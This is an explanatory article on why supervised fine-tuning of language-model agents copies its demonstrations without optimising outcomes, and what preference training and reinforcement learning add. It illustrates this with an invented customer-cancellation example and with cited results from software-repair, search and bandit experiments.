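# Why supervised fine-tuning does not optimise long-run outcomes in language-model agents, and what preference training adds

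## Decision agents and the stages of their training

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. A decision agent is a language model that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives the next observation. Companies and researchers use these agents to repair software, search the web, answer customers and operate other programs. Training for this work usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect examples of good behaviour and adjust the model to make the tokens in those examples more probable.

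SFT trains a model to imitate recorded decisions. It can teach the model the right formats, how to use tools and sensible patterns of reasoning, but the training signal depends only on how closely the model matches the record, not on the results of those decisions. Preference training and online reinforcement learning do use results. Preference training uses pairs of actions, or of whole attempts at the same task, with the better one labelled. In online reinforcement learning, the model makes its own decisions and is scored on what happens. Stating exactly what SFT leaves out, and how much of it the other methods restore, requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning.

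### The agent loop

Software repair is a convenient example because a computer can check the result. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained repair agents on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from real bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task consists of a code repository, a written description of the problem and a set of executable tests. The agent reads the description and takes a first action, such as searching for a function it mentions. The environment, a sandboxed computer with a copy of the repository, runs the search and returns the matching lines as the first observation. The agent might then open a file, change a line, run the program, get an error message and try something else. The loop stops when the agent issues a "finish" action or reaches the turn limit. A verifier then runs the tests on the final code and records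 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise.

The model only writes text. A surrounding program, which *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) calls the agent harness, finds the tool call in the model's output, executes it and adds the formatted result to the text the model reads at the next step. Tools vary between agents. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave their repair agent basic command-line operations, a file viewer, an editor that replaces one string with another, and a finish action. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a single tool that runs any shell command, and an attempt at a task took tens to hundreds of calls.

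### State, policy, trajectory and return

The state is everything available to the agent when it chooses. For a language model this is usually the whole interaction history: the task description x, every earlier action a and every observation o that came back. At step t,

s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}).

Huang and colleagues form each new state by appending the latest action and observation to the previous state. A bad edit at step 3 is therefore still part of the state at step 30.

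The history describes only part of the environment. A repository holds files that the agent has never opened. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked repair tasks, the agent never sees the tests that decide success. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore distinguishes the environment's state, part of which may be unobservable, from the context that the model reads. From here on, "state" means that context.

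The policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) that the model chooses action a in state s. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a mapping from histories to probability distributions over actions. An action here is one whole turn, typically some written reasoning followed by a tool call, so it consists of many tokens. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) instead counts each token as an action, and under that definition one repair contains thousands of decisions.

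A trajectory, τ, is one sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end. Its horizon is the number of decisions in it, which developers cap to limit cost. Huang and colleagues allowed 20 steps when they collected training trajectories and 50 when they tested the agent, while Li and colleagues allowed up to 100 for both.

The return, R(τ), is the total score of a trajectory, the measured form of its outcome. The goal of training can then take the form of one quantity to maximise, the expected return:

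J(π) = E_{τ∼π}[R(τ)].

J(π) is the average return over the trajectories that the policy π produces. The general formula in Kumar and colleagues adds up the rewards from every step and multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ, which sets how much the future counts. Software repair normally has a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so without discounting, J(π) is the share of tasks that the agent solves.

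The policy determines what the agent does in a given state and, through the consequences of those actions, which states it reaches. Both affect J(π), so making one action slightly more probable can change J(π) through everything that comes after that action.

### The usual sequence of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the complete training sequence for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary text, including web pages and scientific papers. It then trains on a further 100 billion tokens that concentrate on mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 of 56 days on a large computing cluster. SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning took the other nine.

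SFT trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt or state with the response to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million demonstrations for their smaller reasoning model, and Chang and colleagues used 9.01 million from 17 public datasets. When training an agent, a demonstration can be an entire trajectory. Trajectories are long, so coding-agent examples made up 6% of the Amazon dataset but almost 20% of the tokens that counted in training. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes SFT in two stages, the first on general reasoning and the second on tool use and long tasks.

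The "expert" that provides these demonstrations is often a stronger language model than the one in training. Much of both the Olmo and the Amazon data came from other language models.

When processing the data, Chang and colleagues kept system messages, user turns and tool observations as context but gave them zero weight in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Of the 44.5 billion tokens, 27.0 billion counted towards the loss. Training therefore teaches the model to write the expert's next action given the history, but not to predict what the environment will send back.

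The preference stage trains the model on preference pairs, which are two actions or trajectories for the same task, with one labelled "better". The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the relative probability of the better item without a separate reward model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, built such pairs for a research agent at Thomson Reuters that works on legal, tax and news questions. They recorded full research trajectories and had several models continue from a chosen decision, each with the same history. In one group of pairs, the worse continuation answers from memory without searching, and the better one starts by calling a search tool.

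Online reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but no reference answers. The current model keeps acting in the environment and learns from the returns. Chang and colleagues trained their coding agent on about 4,000 tasks with executable tests, after removing those the model solved reliably or never solved. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the returns of several attempts at the same task. The tasks take little storage, but every return requires a fresh sandbox, a full episode and a run of the test suite. The team ended this stage when it ran out of compute, not when the model had stopped improving.

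*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the usual arrangement. This order is practical because a 0-or-1 return provides little training signal until some attempts succeed, and a model that cannot write a valid tool call will rarely succeed. Chang and colleagues credit SFT with supplying the formats that automatic checkers can read and enough early successes to reinforce.

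Beyond that, practice varies a good deal:

- Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning gained more after DPO than directly after SFT. They also trained a research variant with reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained model.
- Chang and colleagues followed SFT with seven reinforcement-learning stages and no DPO. In the last stage a learned reward model scores open-ended answers. They preferred this to DPO because the reward then applies to the model's own current output and not to a fixed set of pairs.
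- Chen and colleagues went from two DPO stages to online reinforcement learning and left out a separate SFT stage, on the ground that it tends to change behaviour aggressively and cause forgetting. Their starting point was an open model that already followed instructions, so their case does not show that an agent can do without SFT.

The Olmo scores also did not all improve at every stage. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of exact instruction following, its score fell from 83.9% after SFT to 80.6% after DPO, then rose to 89.0% after reinforcement learning. Neither test involves a long series of decisions, so the figures are weak evidence about agents.

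### A common form for the training step

These methods look quite different in code, but a good part of the difference comes down to three choices. Li and colleagues write the training step in a common form, in which the model's parameters change so as to increase

E_{s∼p_s, a∼p_a}[ w(s,a) log π(a|s) ].

Here p_s is the source of the states, p_a is the source of the actions and w(s,a) is a weight. Raising log π(a|s) makes action a more probable in state s. A larger positive weight increases the strength of this effect, a weight of zero leaves the example out, and a negative weight makes the action less probable. During the step, the states, actions and weights are treated as fixed data, and only the model's probabilities change. Many methods also subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of an earlier model.

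| Method | Who visits the states | Who supplies the actions | Weight w(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (behaviour cloning) | The expert | The expert | 1 |
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning | The current model | The current model | Advantage, A(s,a) |

Behaviour cloning is the older name, from robotics and control, for using SFT to imitate an expert's actions. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, are reinforcement-learning methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions according to how well those actions turned out.

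An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the agent would normally achieve from the same state. Kumar and colleagues define it as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where Q is the expected future return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected future return from state s in general. Suppose a repair agent fixes the bug 30% of the time from some state, but 50% of the time when it first writes a short script to reproduce the fault. Writing the script has an advantage of 0.2. An action that lowers the chance to 10% has an advantage of −0.2, and training makes the agent less likely to take it.

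Nobody knows Q and V exactly, so each method has to estimate the advantage. The simplest form of GRPO takes the return of each attempt and subtracts the group's average return. If two of eight attempts at a bug pass the tests, the average return is 0.25, so the actions in the two successful attempts get a weight of 0.75 and those in the six failures get −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of returns within the group. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the task contributes nothing to that training step.

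The weight in the SFT row is constant. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) interprets it as a return of 1 minus a baseline of 0, which treats every recorded trajectory as equally good, and as good as possible. Developers can take outcomes into account by filtering the trajectories before training. For their SFT comparison, Li and colleagues generated one trajectory for each of 2,338 training tasks and kept only the 684 whose final code passed the tests, which is equivalent to giving those trajectories a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Within a successful trajectory, though, a wasted search still has the same weight as the edit that fixed the bug.

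The table shows one way to describe the training, and there are others. Jiang and colleagues rewrite the SFT step as reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs. An output earns a reward only if it exactly matches the recorded one, and that reward is divided by the output's probability. The resulting update is identical to the SFT update, and the reward still depends on agreement with the record rather than on task success. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) starts from the combined goal of succeeding at the task while staying close to the demonstrations. It derives a gradient with two separate parts, a reward part computed on the model's own samples and an SFT part computed on the demonstrations.

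Because the three choices are independent, other combinations are possible. Li and colleagues' own method uses states that the learning model has partly reached by itself and has the expert choose what to do there. DPO fits the pattern less closely because its weights depend on both items in a pair, but its updates still push the model toward the better item and away from the worse one.

### Two ways to answer a customer

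A small invented example lets us compare the methods numerically. A company wants an agent to handle customers who write in to cancel a subscription. In the opening state, the agent has only the customer's message. It can offer a discount immediately or first ask what is wrong.

Conversations that open with the discount have an average return of 5, and those that open with the question average 8, because some customers have a fault that the company can fix, and they stay at full price once it is fixed. The return measures value to the company once the matter is over, in arbitrary units. Both averages already include everything that happens after the first reply, so the first reply is the only decision to study.

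The company's training data consists of transcripts containing customers' messages and its human staff's replies. The staff offered the discount 70% of the time and asked the question the other 30%. The transcripts don't include the returns, which are recorded in the company's accounts.

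## What the supervised loss optimises

SFT can learn from the company's transcripts, but not from its accounts. For each recorded state s and action a, the loss is −log π(a|s), using the natural logarithm. It is zero when the model gives the recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training reduces the average over the data:

L(π) = E_{s∼p_s, a∼π_g}[ −log π(a|s) ].

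Here π_g is the data-generating policy, meaning the behaviour of the people or models that produced the record. The return R does not appear in the formula.

### The minimum is a copy of the data's source

Lin, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Rec-R1*, use a standard identity to show where this training leads. In any one state, the average loss splits into two parts:

E_{a∼π_g}[ −log π(a|s) ] = H(π_g) + D_KL(π_g ‖ π).

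The first part, the entropy H, measures how varied the recorded actions are, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces π_g exactly.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the model can represent π_g, training finds the best solution, and the data are plentiful. Real training meets these only roughly. None of them concerns the quality of π_g, so the argument applies equally to an excellent source and a poor one.

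In the cancellation example, an agent that copies the staff's 70/30 split between the discount and the question has a loss of

0.7 × (−log 0.7) + 0.3 × (−log 0.3) = 0.61

and an average return of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.90. An agent that asks first 95% of the time earns more, but has a much higher loss:

| First reply | SFT loss | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 30% of the time, like the staff | 0.61 | 5.90 |
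| Asks 95% of the time | 2.11 | 7.85 |

An agent that always asked would earn the maximum of 8, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a reply the staff often used.

Let p be the probability of asking and z the raw score from which the model computes it. As z rises, the loss changes at the rate p − 0.3 and the return at the rate 3p(1 − p). At p = 0.3, the loss has zero slope, so SFT stops there, but the return is still rising at a rate of 0.63, so increasing p further would improve it. If the returns for asking and not asking were swapped, SFT would produce the same agent, with an average return of 7.10.

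Good demonstrations reduce the problem, since a copy of an excellent policy is also excellent, but they don't always remove it. Many questions have several correct answers, and the likelihood depends on which one the demonstrator happened to choose. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* proves that maximising likelihood can fail even when every demonstration is correct, if the demonstrator's way of choosing can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper's alternative method assumes only that the rule separating correct from incorrect answers comes from a limited set.

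### Decisive words and filler

The loss gives every token in a reply equal weight. Suppose a reply has 60 tokens, and its first few words determine whether it offers a discount or asks a question. For an agent that copies the staff, that choice adds 0.61 to the average loss. If the rest of the wording adds 0.5 per token, it contributes about 30. Improving the wording by 5% would then lower the loss by 1.5, which is as much as the loss rises when the agent goes from asking 30% of the time to 95%. A model with unlimited capacity and data could fit both the choice and the wording perfectly, but a real model gets most of its training signal from the wording.

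*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this imbalance in models that check their own answers. It divides the policy into sampling, which writes an attempt in hundreds of tokens, and a short decision to stop or try again. Its theorem is about the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Long attempts dominate this penalty because it has one term per token. The paper extends the conclusion to SFT by analogy.

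In one experiment, researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, one by SFT on worked examples that included checking and retrying, and the other by reinforcement learning. On three-digit by five-digit problems, the two scored 94% and 92%. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the SFT model's score fell to 49%, while the reinforcement-learning model scored 90%. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, they scored 0% and 34%. The SFT model almost never rejected a wrong answer on the harder problems, while the reinforcement-learning model still rejected roughly 40–60% of its wrong answers.

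Token counts alone cannot explain this difference, because reinforcement learning also spreads its signal over every token in an attempt. But reinforcement learning weights that signal by the result. Filler that appears equally often in good and bad attempts is made more likely by some and less likely by others, and these changes largely cancel. A decision that makes success more likely appears more often in good attempts, so the increases in its probability outweigh the decreases. SFT raises the probability of every token it trains on, whether filler or decision.

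### Two experiments on copying

Rec-R1 is a method for training a language model on the results of a search or recommendation system. In the experiment that includes SFT, a 3-billion-parameter model rewrites shopping queries for a search engine that matches words. The score, NDCG@100, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant products appear near the top of the first 100 results. Lin and colleagues trained four SFT variants on queries written by GPT-4o, which differed in whether they used written reasoning and a structured answer format. They also trained the same starting model with GRPO, using a version of the search score as the reward.

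| Model | Average score over four product categories |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.2 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's queries (four variants) | 23.3–25.6 |
| GPT-4o, the teacher | 26.1 |
| GRPO on search results | 32.2 |

SFT closed most of the performance gap between the model and its teacher, and training on results raised the model well above the teacher. Each task consists of a single decision, so errors that accumulate over many steps cannot explain the difference between the two methods. SFT also reduced some of the model's general ability. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the four SFT variants lost between 23 and 28 points, while the GRPO model gained about two.

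Lin and colleagues conclude that an SFT model can approach its teacher's performance but never exceed it. That is slightly too strong. They also prove that, for a score between 0 and R_max,

|J(π) − J(π_g)| ≤ R_max √(½ D_KL(π_g ‖ π)),

where the divergence is an average over states. The bound applies in both directions, so an imperfect copy can be somewhat better than the original as well as somewhat worse. In their own results, SFT beat GPT-4o in two of 16 comparisons, by less than a point each time.

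For most of their other tests, they relied on the convergence argument and used GPT-4o's score in place of an SFT result. Those tests therefore compare reinforcement learning with the teacher, GPT-4o, rather than with an actual SFT model. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on most of them, but on reordering a list of video games it scored 53.0 and GPT-4o scored 61.6.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) show the copying more directly in an earlier study, *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They trained an agent on 9,875 hours of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a console game in which players begin a match by running to one of three launch pads. The agent reads the screen and outputs controller movements. It is not a language model, but it uses the same type of neural network and the same imitation loss.

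Over 1,000 test runs, the agent reached one of the three launch pads 56% of the time. It visited them in roughly the same proportions as humans did, favouring the middle one. After fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, it reached a pad 89% of the time and spread its visits more evenly, as in the new data. The better demonstrations made the agent more competent but did not train it to favour one pad, because runs to each pad were equally good examples to copy.

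To direct the agent to a single pad, the team ranked the agent's runs. Those that reached the chosen pad came first, then those that reached another pad, then those that reached none, with shorter runs ahead of longer ones. A program supplied these preferences, so the study doesn't test noisy human judgement. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and then let the agent play 9,600 more episodes, reinforcing runs with high predicted reward. The agent learned to go to the left pad consistently.

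The right pad was harder, and the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after the same training. Only 1% of the fine-tuned agent's successful runs to the right pad had started on the right-hand side, so training had almost no successes from there to reinforce. The team solved this by adding a round of imitation before the online stage, using the 20% of runs that the reward model scored highest. This round used the ordinary SFT loss, and information about outcomes entered through the choice of runs.

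### Filtering, weighting and conditioning on returns

To see the limits of this approach, suppose every conversation in the cancellation example ends with a return of either 10 or 0. The discount then succeeds half the time and the question 80% of the time, so their average returns are still 5 and 8.

Of 100 recorded conversations, 70 open with the discount, and 35 of those succeed. The other 30 open with the question, and 24 of those succeed. If the company trains the agent on only the 59 successes, the agent will open with the question in 24 out of 59 cases, or 41%. Its average return will rise from 5.90 to 6.22.

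Weighting each example's loss by its return has the same effect here, because every return is either 10 or 0. A third method, return conditioning, keeps every transcript and writes its return into the state. At test time, the developer enters the return they want. Jelley and colleagues trace this idea to Decision Transformer, a 2021 system. Of the transcripts labelled 10, 41% open with the question, so an agent given a target of 10 will ask it 41% of the time.

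With returns of this kind, all three methods lead to

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_g(a|s) · Q(s,a),

where Q(s,a) is again the expected return after action a. (With a wider range of returns, their results can differ.) Outcomes now matter, but so does the staff's habit. A good action that was rare in the data remains fairly rare, and filtering also keeps the weaker openings that happened to end well.

If the company repeats the process, each time filtering fresh conversations from the newest agent, the odds of asking first grow by a factor of 1.6 each round, and after eight rounds the agent asks about 95% of the time. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows why. When a model trains on its own successful attempts, the SFT gradient matches that of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with rewards of 0 and 1, up to a scale factor equal to the share of attempts that succeed.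 The company is then doing a simple form of online reinforcement learning, because each round needs new conversations from the current agent.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a single round of filtering achieves. They first rewrite the expected return as an average over recorded trajectories:

J(π) = E_{τ∼π_g}[ (π(τ)/π_g(τ)) · R(τ) ].

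The ratio corrects for how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce each trajectory. The correction works only if the data cover everything the new policy might do. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio gives, for returns that are never negative,

J(π) ≥ E_{τ∼π_g}[ R(τ) · log π(τ) ] + constant.

If R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the right-hand side is the negative of the SFT loss on the successful trajectories, up to a constant factor. Filtered SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected return.

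The bound is exact when the model matches the data, and it loosens as the model moves away. In the example, the bound and the true return are both 5.90 when the agent asks 30% of the time. At 41%, where the true return is 6.22, the bound reaches its maximum of 6.05, so training on the bound stops there. At 95% the true return is 7.85 and the bound is −0.57.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to recorded trajectories that have become more likely under a policy closer to the current one. This method, importance-weighted SFT, can approximate the repeated rounds without collecting new data. A language model trained this way scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME and did better than ordinary SFT on the same data. However, a trajectory's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its decisions. If each of 30 decisions becomes only 1.2 times as likely, the weight is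 237. A few examples can therefore dominate training, so implementations restrict the weights. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, clips them with settings of 0.2 and 1.8.

Filtering does not always help. Lin and colleagues also trained their query model on outputs from GPT-4o and two Claude models, keeping only the outputs that scored above half of the maximum. The model's average score was 23.9, within the range of their unfiltered SFT models. The teachers also differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

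### Joining the good halves of two trajectories

Filtering has another limitation when a task has several stages. For example, a repair agent might have to locate a fault and then fix it, with one point for doing each well. The data contain two trajectories. In the first, the agent locates the fault efficiently but writes a poor fix. In the second, it searches badly but eventually reaches the same place and writes a good fix. Each trajectory has a return of 1, although together they show how to earn 2.

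Filtering for a return of 2 leaves no trajectories to train on. If the filter accepts a return of 1, it keeps both trajectories with equal weight, and the resulting agent chooses the good search half the time and the good fix half the time, so its average return is still 1. Weighting by total return changes nothing, because the totals are equal. With return conditioning, the agent has no example of a return of 2 to imitate.

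Weighting each action only by the points that come after it gives the good fix a weight of 1 and the poor fix a weight of 0. But the good search still gets no more credit than the bad one, because a poor fix followed it in the record.

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without further interaction, can solve both halves by estimating Q. It first learns that, once the agent has found the fault, the best continuation is worth 1 point. It then adds this value to the point for a good search, regardless of what came next in that trajectory. The good search is worth 2 and the bad search 1, so an agent that takes the highest-valued action at each stage does both well.

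This calculation treats "the agent has found the fault" as one state that the two trajectories share. Strictly, the states differ because the trajectories have different histories, so the model has to treat them as equivalent when fixing the bug. If it doesn't, offline reinforcement learning cannot combine the two trajectories either. Sampling new attempts can also combine them. If the agent trained on both trajectories picks each stage independently, it will get both stages right in about a quarter of its attempts, and a second round of filtering can keep those.

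### The implicit reward and dynamic fine-tuning

Another group of papers looks for a reward that is already present in the SFT loss. The starting point is the exact-match reward that Jiang and colleagues use to rewrite the SFT step. Suppose the model gives the recorded answer y* a probability of 0.01. If it generated answers itself, one in 100 would match. A reward of 100 for each match would make the average update equal to the one from training on y* directly:

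−∇L = E_{y∼π}[ (1/π(y|x)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y|x) ].

The term 1[y = y*] equals 1 when y matches y* and 0 otherwise. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward and high variance. The high variance arises only in the rewritten version, because ordinary SFT takes y* directly from the dataset and doesn't need the model to generate it.

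Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the factor 1/π makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples, because it gives outsized rewards for answers to which the model assigns low probability. To correct this, they propose dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each token by p, the model's current probability for that token. The loss per token becomes −p̄ log p, where p̄ is the value of p, held constant during the update. This requires changing one line of code.

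The effect is clearest in the push on the raw score of the recorded token, which is 1 − p in SFT and p(1 − p) in DFT. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99 in SFT and about 0.01 in DFT, so DFT nearly ignores tokens to which the model gives a very low probability. At 0.5, the push is 0.5 in SFT and 0.25 in DFT, and at 0.9 the two are almost equal. The SFT push on this score never exceeds 1, although the 1/π factor might suggest that it grows without limit.

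Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) outperformed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 15.9% before training to 18.0% with SFT and 31.6% with DFT. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 21.3% to 23.6% and 37.2%. On the 2024 AIME, SFT reduced the larger model's accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. Another team, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison in *RASFT* with 10,000 solutions and six benchmarks. The smaller model scored 13.5% with SFT and 24.2% with DFT, and DFT also did better on programming tests.

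DFT still uses no information about returns. Because p multiplied by the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, DFT raises the average probability of the recorded tokens, whereas SFT raises their average log-probability. The policy that maximises average probability always picks the most common recorded choice. In the cancellation example, DFT would lead the agent to offer the discount every time, and the average return would be 5.00, compared with 5.90 from plain copying.

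This may also explain part of the success in mathematics. The most common next step in a set of correct solutions is usually sound, so concentrating probability on it does little harm. Answers in the tests were also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a more concentrated model chooses unlikely steps less often.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) found DFT unstable in some other tasks and added a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In tests by Miao and colleagues, this anchored version scored slightly higher than DFT on mathematics with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (25.0% against 24.2%) but lower with the 7-billion-parameter model (29.5% against 32.1%).

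Other papers also interpret SFT as learning a reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, show that SFT is a special case of learning the reward implicit in DPO, which depends on how much more probable an output is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, recover a reward for every token and use it for further reinforcement learning, which improved instruction following. Both rewards are inferred from the demonstrations. If the reference policy chose each opening half the time, such a reward would rate the discount above the question in the company's transcripts, because the staff chose the discount more often.

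Miao and colleagues' own method does use outcomes in training. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the answers. Where the model often succeeds, training relies less on the expert's solution and more on the model's own correct ones. This raised the smaller model's average mathematics score to 27.7%, but unlike ordinary SFT, it requires new attempts from the model and a way to check them.

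## What supervised fine-tuning improves: format, tool use and reasoning

Copying demonstrations is a good way to learn anything they all do correctly. When a repair agent edits a file, it has to write the call with the right brackets and field names, or the harness cannot execute it. In the cancellation example, the loss changed at the rate p − 0.3, because the staff asked first in 30% of conversations. For a bracket that appears in every recorded call, the rate is p − 1, so the loss keeps falling until the model writes the bracket every time. Lowering the loss here also raises the return, because a malformed call achieves nothing.

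The data also contain far more examples of format than of any particular decision. If the 684 successful trajectories that Li and colleagues used for SFT had 30 turns each, they would contain about 20,000 correct tool calls, nearly all laid out as reasoning followed by a call, and 684 examples of the agent stopping with a working patch. But each bug has its own fix, and knowing which line to change in one repository is little help in another.

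Reinforcement learning can fail without SFT first. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning alone on a card game in which the player combines four cards into an expression equal to 24. Every run failed to improve. The model wrote long, rambling replies from which the scoring program could not extract an answer, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning worked after a round of SFT. But when too much SFT had overfitted the model to one version of the rules, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under another.

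A model may need very little data to learn a format. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on ten examples with corrupted content still raised reasoning scores substantially. Since the content was wrong, the model probably learned the form of a solution and used abilities it already had. But the survey also covers work concluding that SFT can give a model abilities it lacked.

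### Submitting a patch and solving the task

Li and colleagues measured format and success separately for their repair agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They tested it on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 would not build on their system. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a submitted patch | 52.1% | 97.6% |
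| Tasks solved | 11.2% | 22.9% |
| Submitted patches that were correct | 21.5% | 23.5% |

The agent learned to submit a patch 97.6% of the time, and it solved twice as many tasks, but more than three quarters of its patches were still wrong. Submitting more often accounts for about 9.8 of the 11.7 percentage points it gained, because it would have solved 21.0% of the tasks at the new submission rate even with its old accuracy per patch.

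This arithmetic may understate how much the repairs improved. The original model probably finished the easier tasks more often. If so, the fine-tuned model had to make better repairs to keep the same accuracy on nearly all tasks. Comparing the two models on only the tasks where both submitted a patch would settle the question, but the published figures don't allow it.

The team had Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, label each unsolved task with one main cause of failure. These labels are less reliable than the solve rates, which come from running tests, but they suggest that the original model rarely had trouble with tool calls. Of the roughly 223 tasks on which the original model submitted nothing, Claude attributed only 3.8% to tool use. In 49.2% the agent used up its turns, and in 29.4% it ran out of context. The main improvement was therefore in finishing the work.

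Many of the new patches contained broken code. Among submitted patches that failed, the share with syntax or runtime errors rose from 6.6% to 20.3%, or from about 13 patches to about 71. The share that edited the wrong file changed little, from 21.1% to 23.8%. So an agent can use the editing tool correctly and still write code that doesn't run.

The post-SFT breakdown of tasks without a submission is doubtful. Only about 11 such tasks remained, so each should account for about 9% of the total, but the published table contains shares of 1.1% and 0.5%. The percentages may be averages over several runs or judgements.

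Reinforcement learning hardly changed either measure. After GRPO on 293 tasks, the same starting model submitted a patch 53.4% of the time and solved 11.6% of the tasks. The training sets differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

### Fluent traces, correct conclusions and matching actions

"Better reasoning" can mean that a model's written reasoning looks more careful, that the model reaches correct conclusions more often, or that it acts on those conclusions. Training can improve any one of these without improving the others.

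Models easily learn to imitate the wording of self-correction. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2025), who varied how many of the SFT examples contained a wrong answer followed by a correction. The trained models readily wrote phrases such as "let me recheck", but they changed a wrong answer to a right one only 3–5% of the time, whatever the mix of examples. Training on examples with more reflection did improve the accuracy of the models' first answers.

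A model can also reach the right conclusion and then act differently. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent faces several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. Pressing the best button so far earns a reasonable amount, but an untried button may be better. An algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) handles this by giving each button a score, in its common form

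average reward so far + √(2 log t / n),

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how often the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses. UCB presses the button with the highest score and treats an untried button as having the highest possible one.

The researchers asked Gemma2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and then act on them. It played 64 bandits for 50 steps each. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the same button as the real algorithm, which happened 87% of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model chose that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this second figure at 64%.)

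By these definitions, the two choices can differ only when an untried button has the highest score. The experiment therefore shows a specific reluctance to explore, and is weaker evidence about whether models ignore their reasoning in general. In a separate test, when the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's performance.

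Nobody had fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model for this task, so SFT on bandits did not cause the gap. SFT is hard to beat on tasks like this, where a program can supply near-optimal actions for every state. Schmied and colleagues built datasets from 32,000 runs of UCB, about 1.6 million decisions, one with written reasoning and one without. Models trained on either dataset lost about as little reward as UCB. Reinforcement learning helped a 2-billion-parameter model try more of the buttons, but its exploration remained worse than UCB's.

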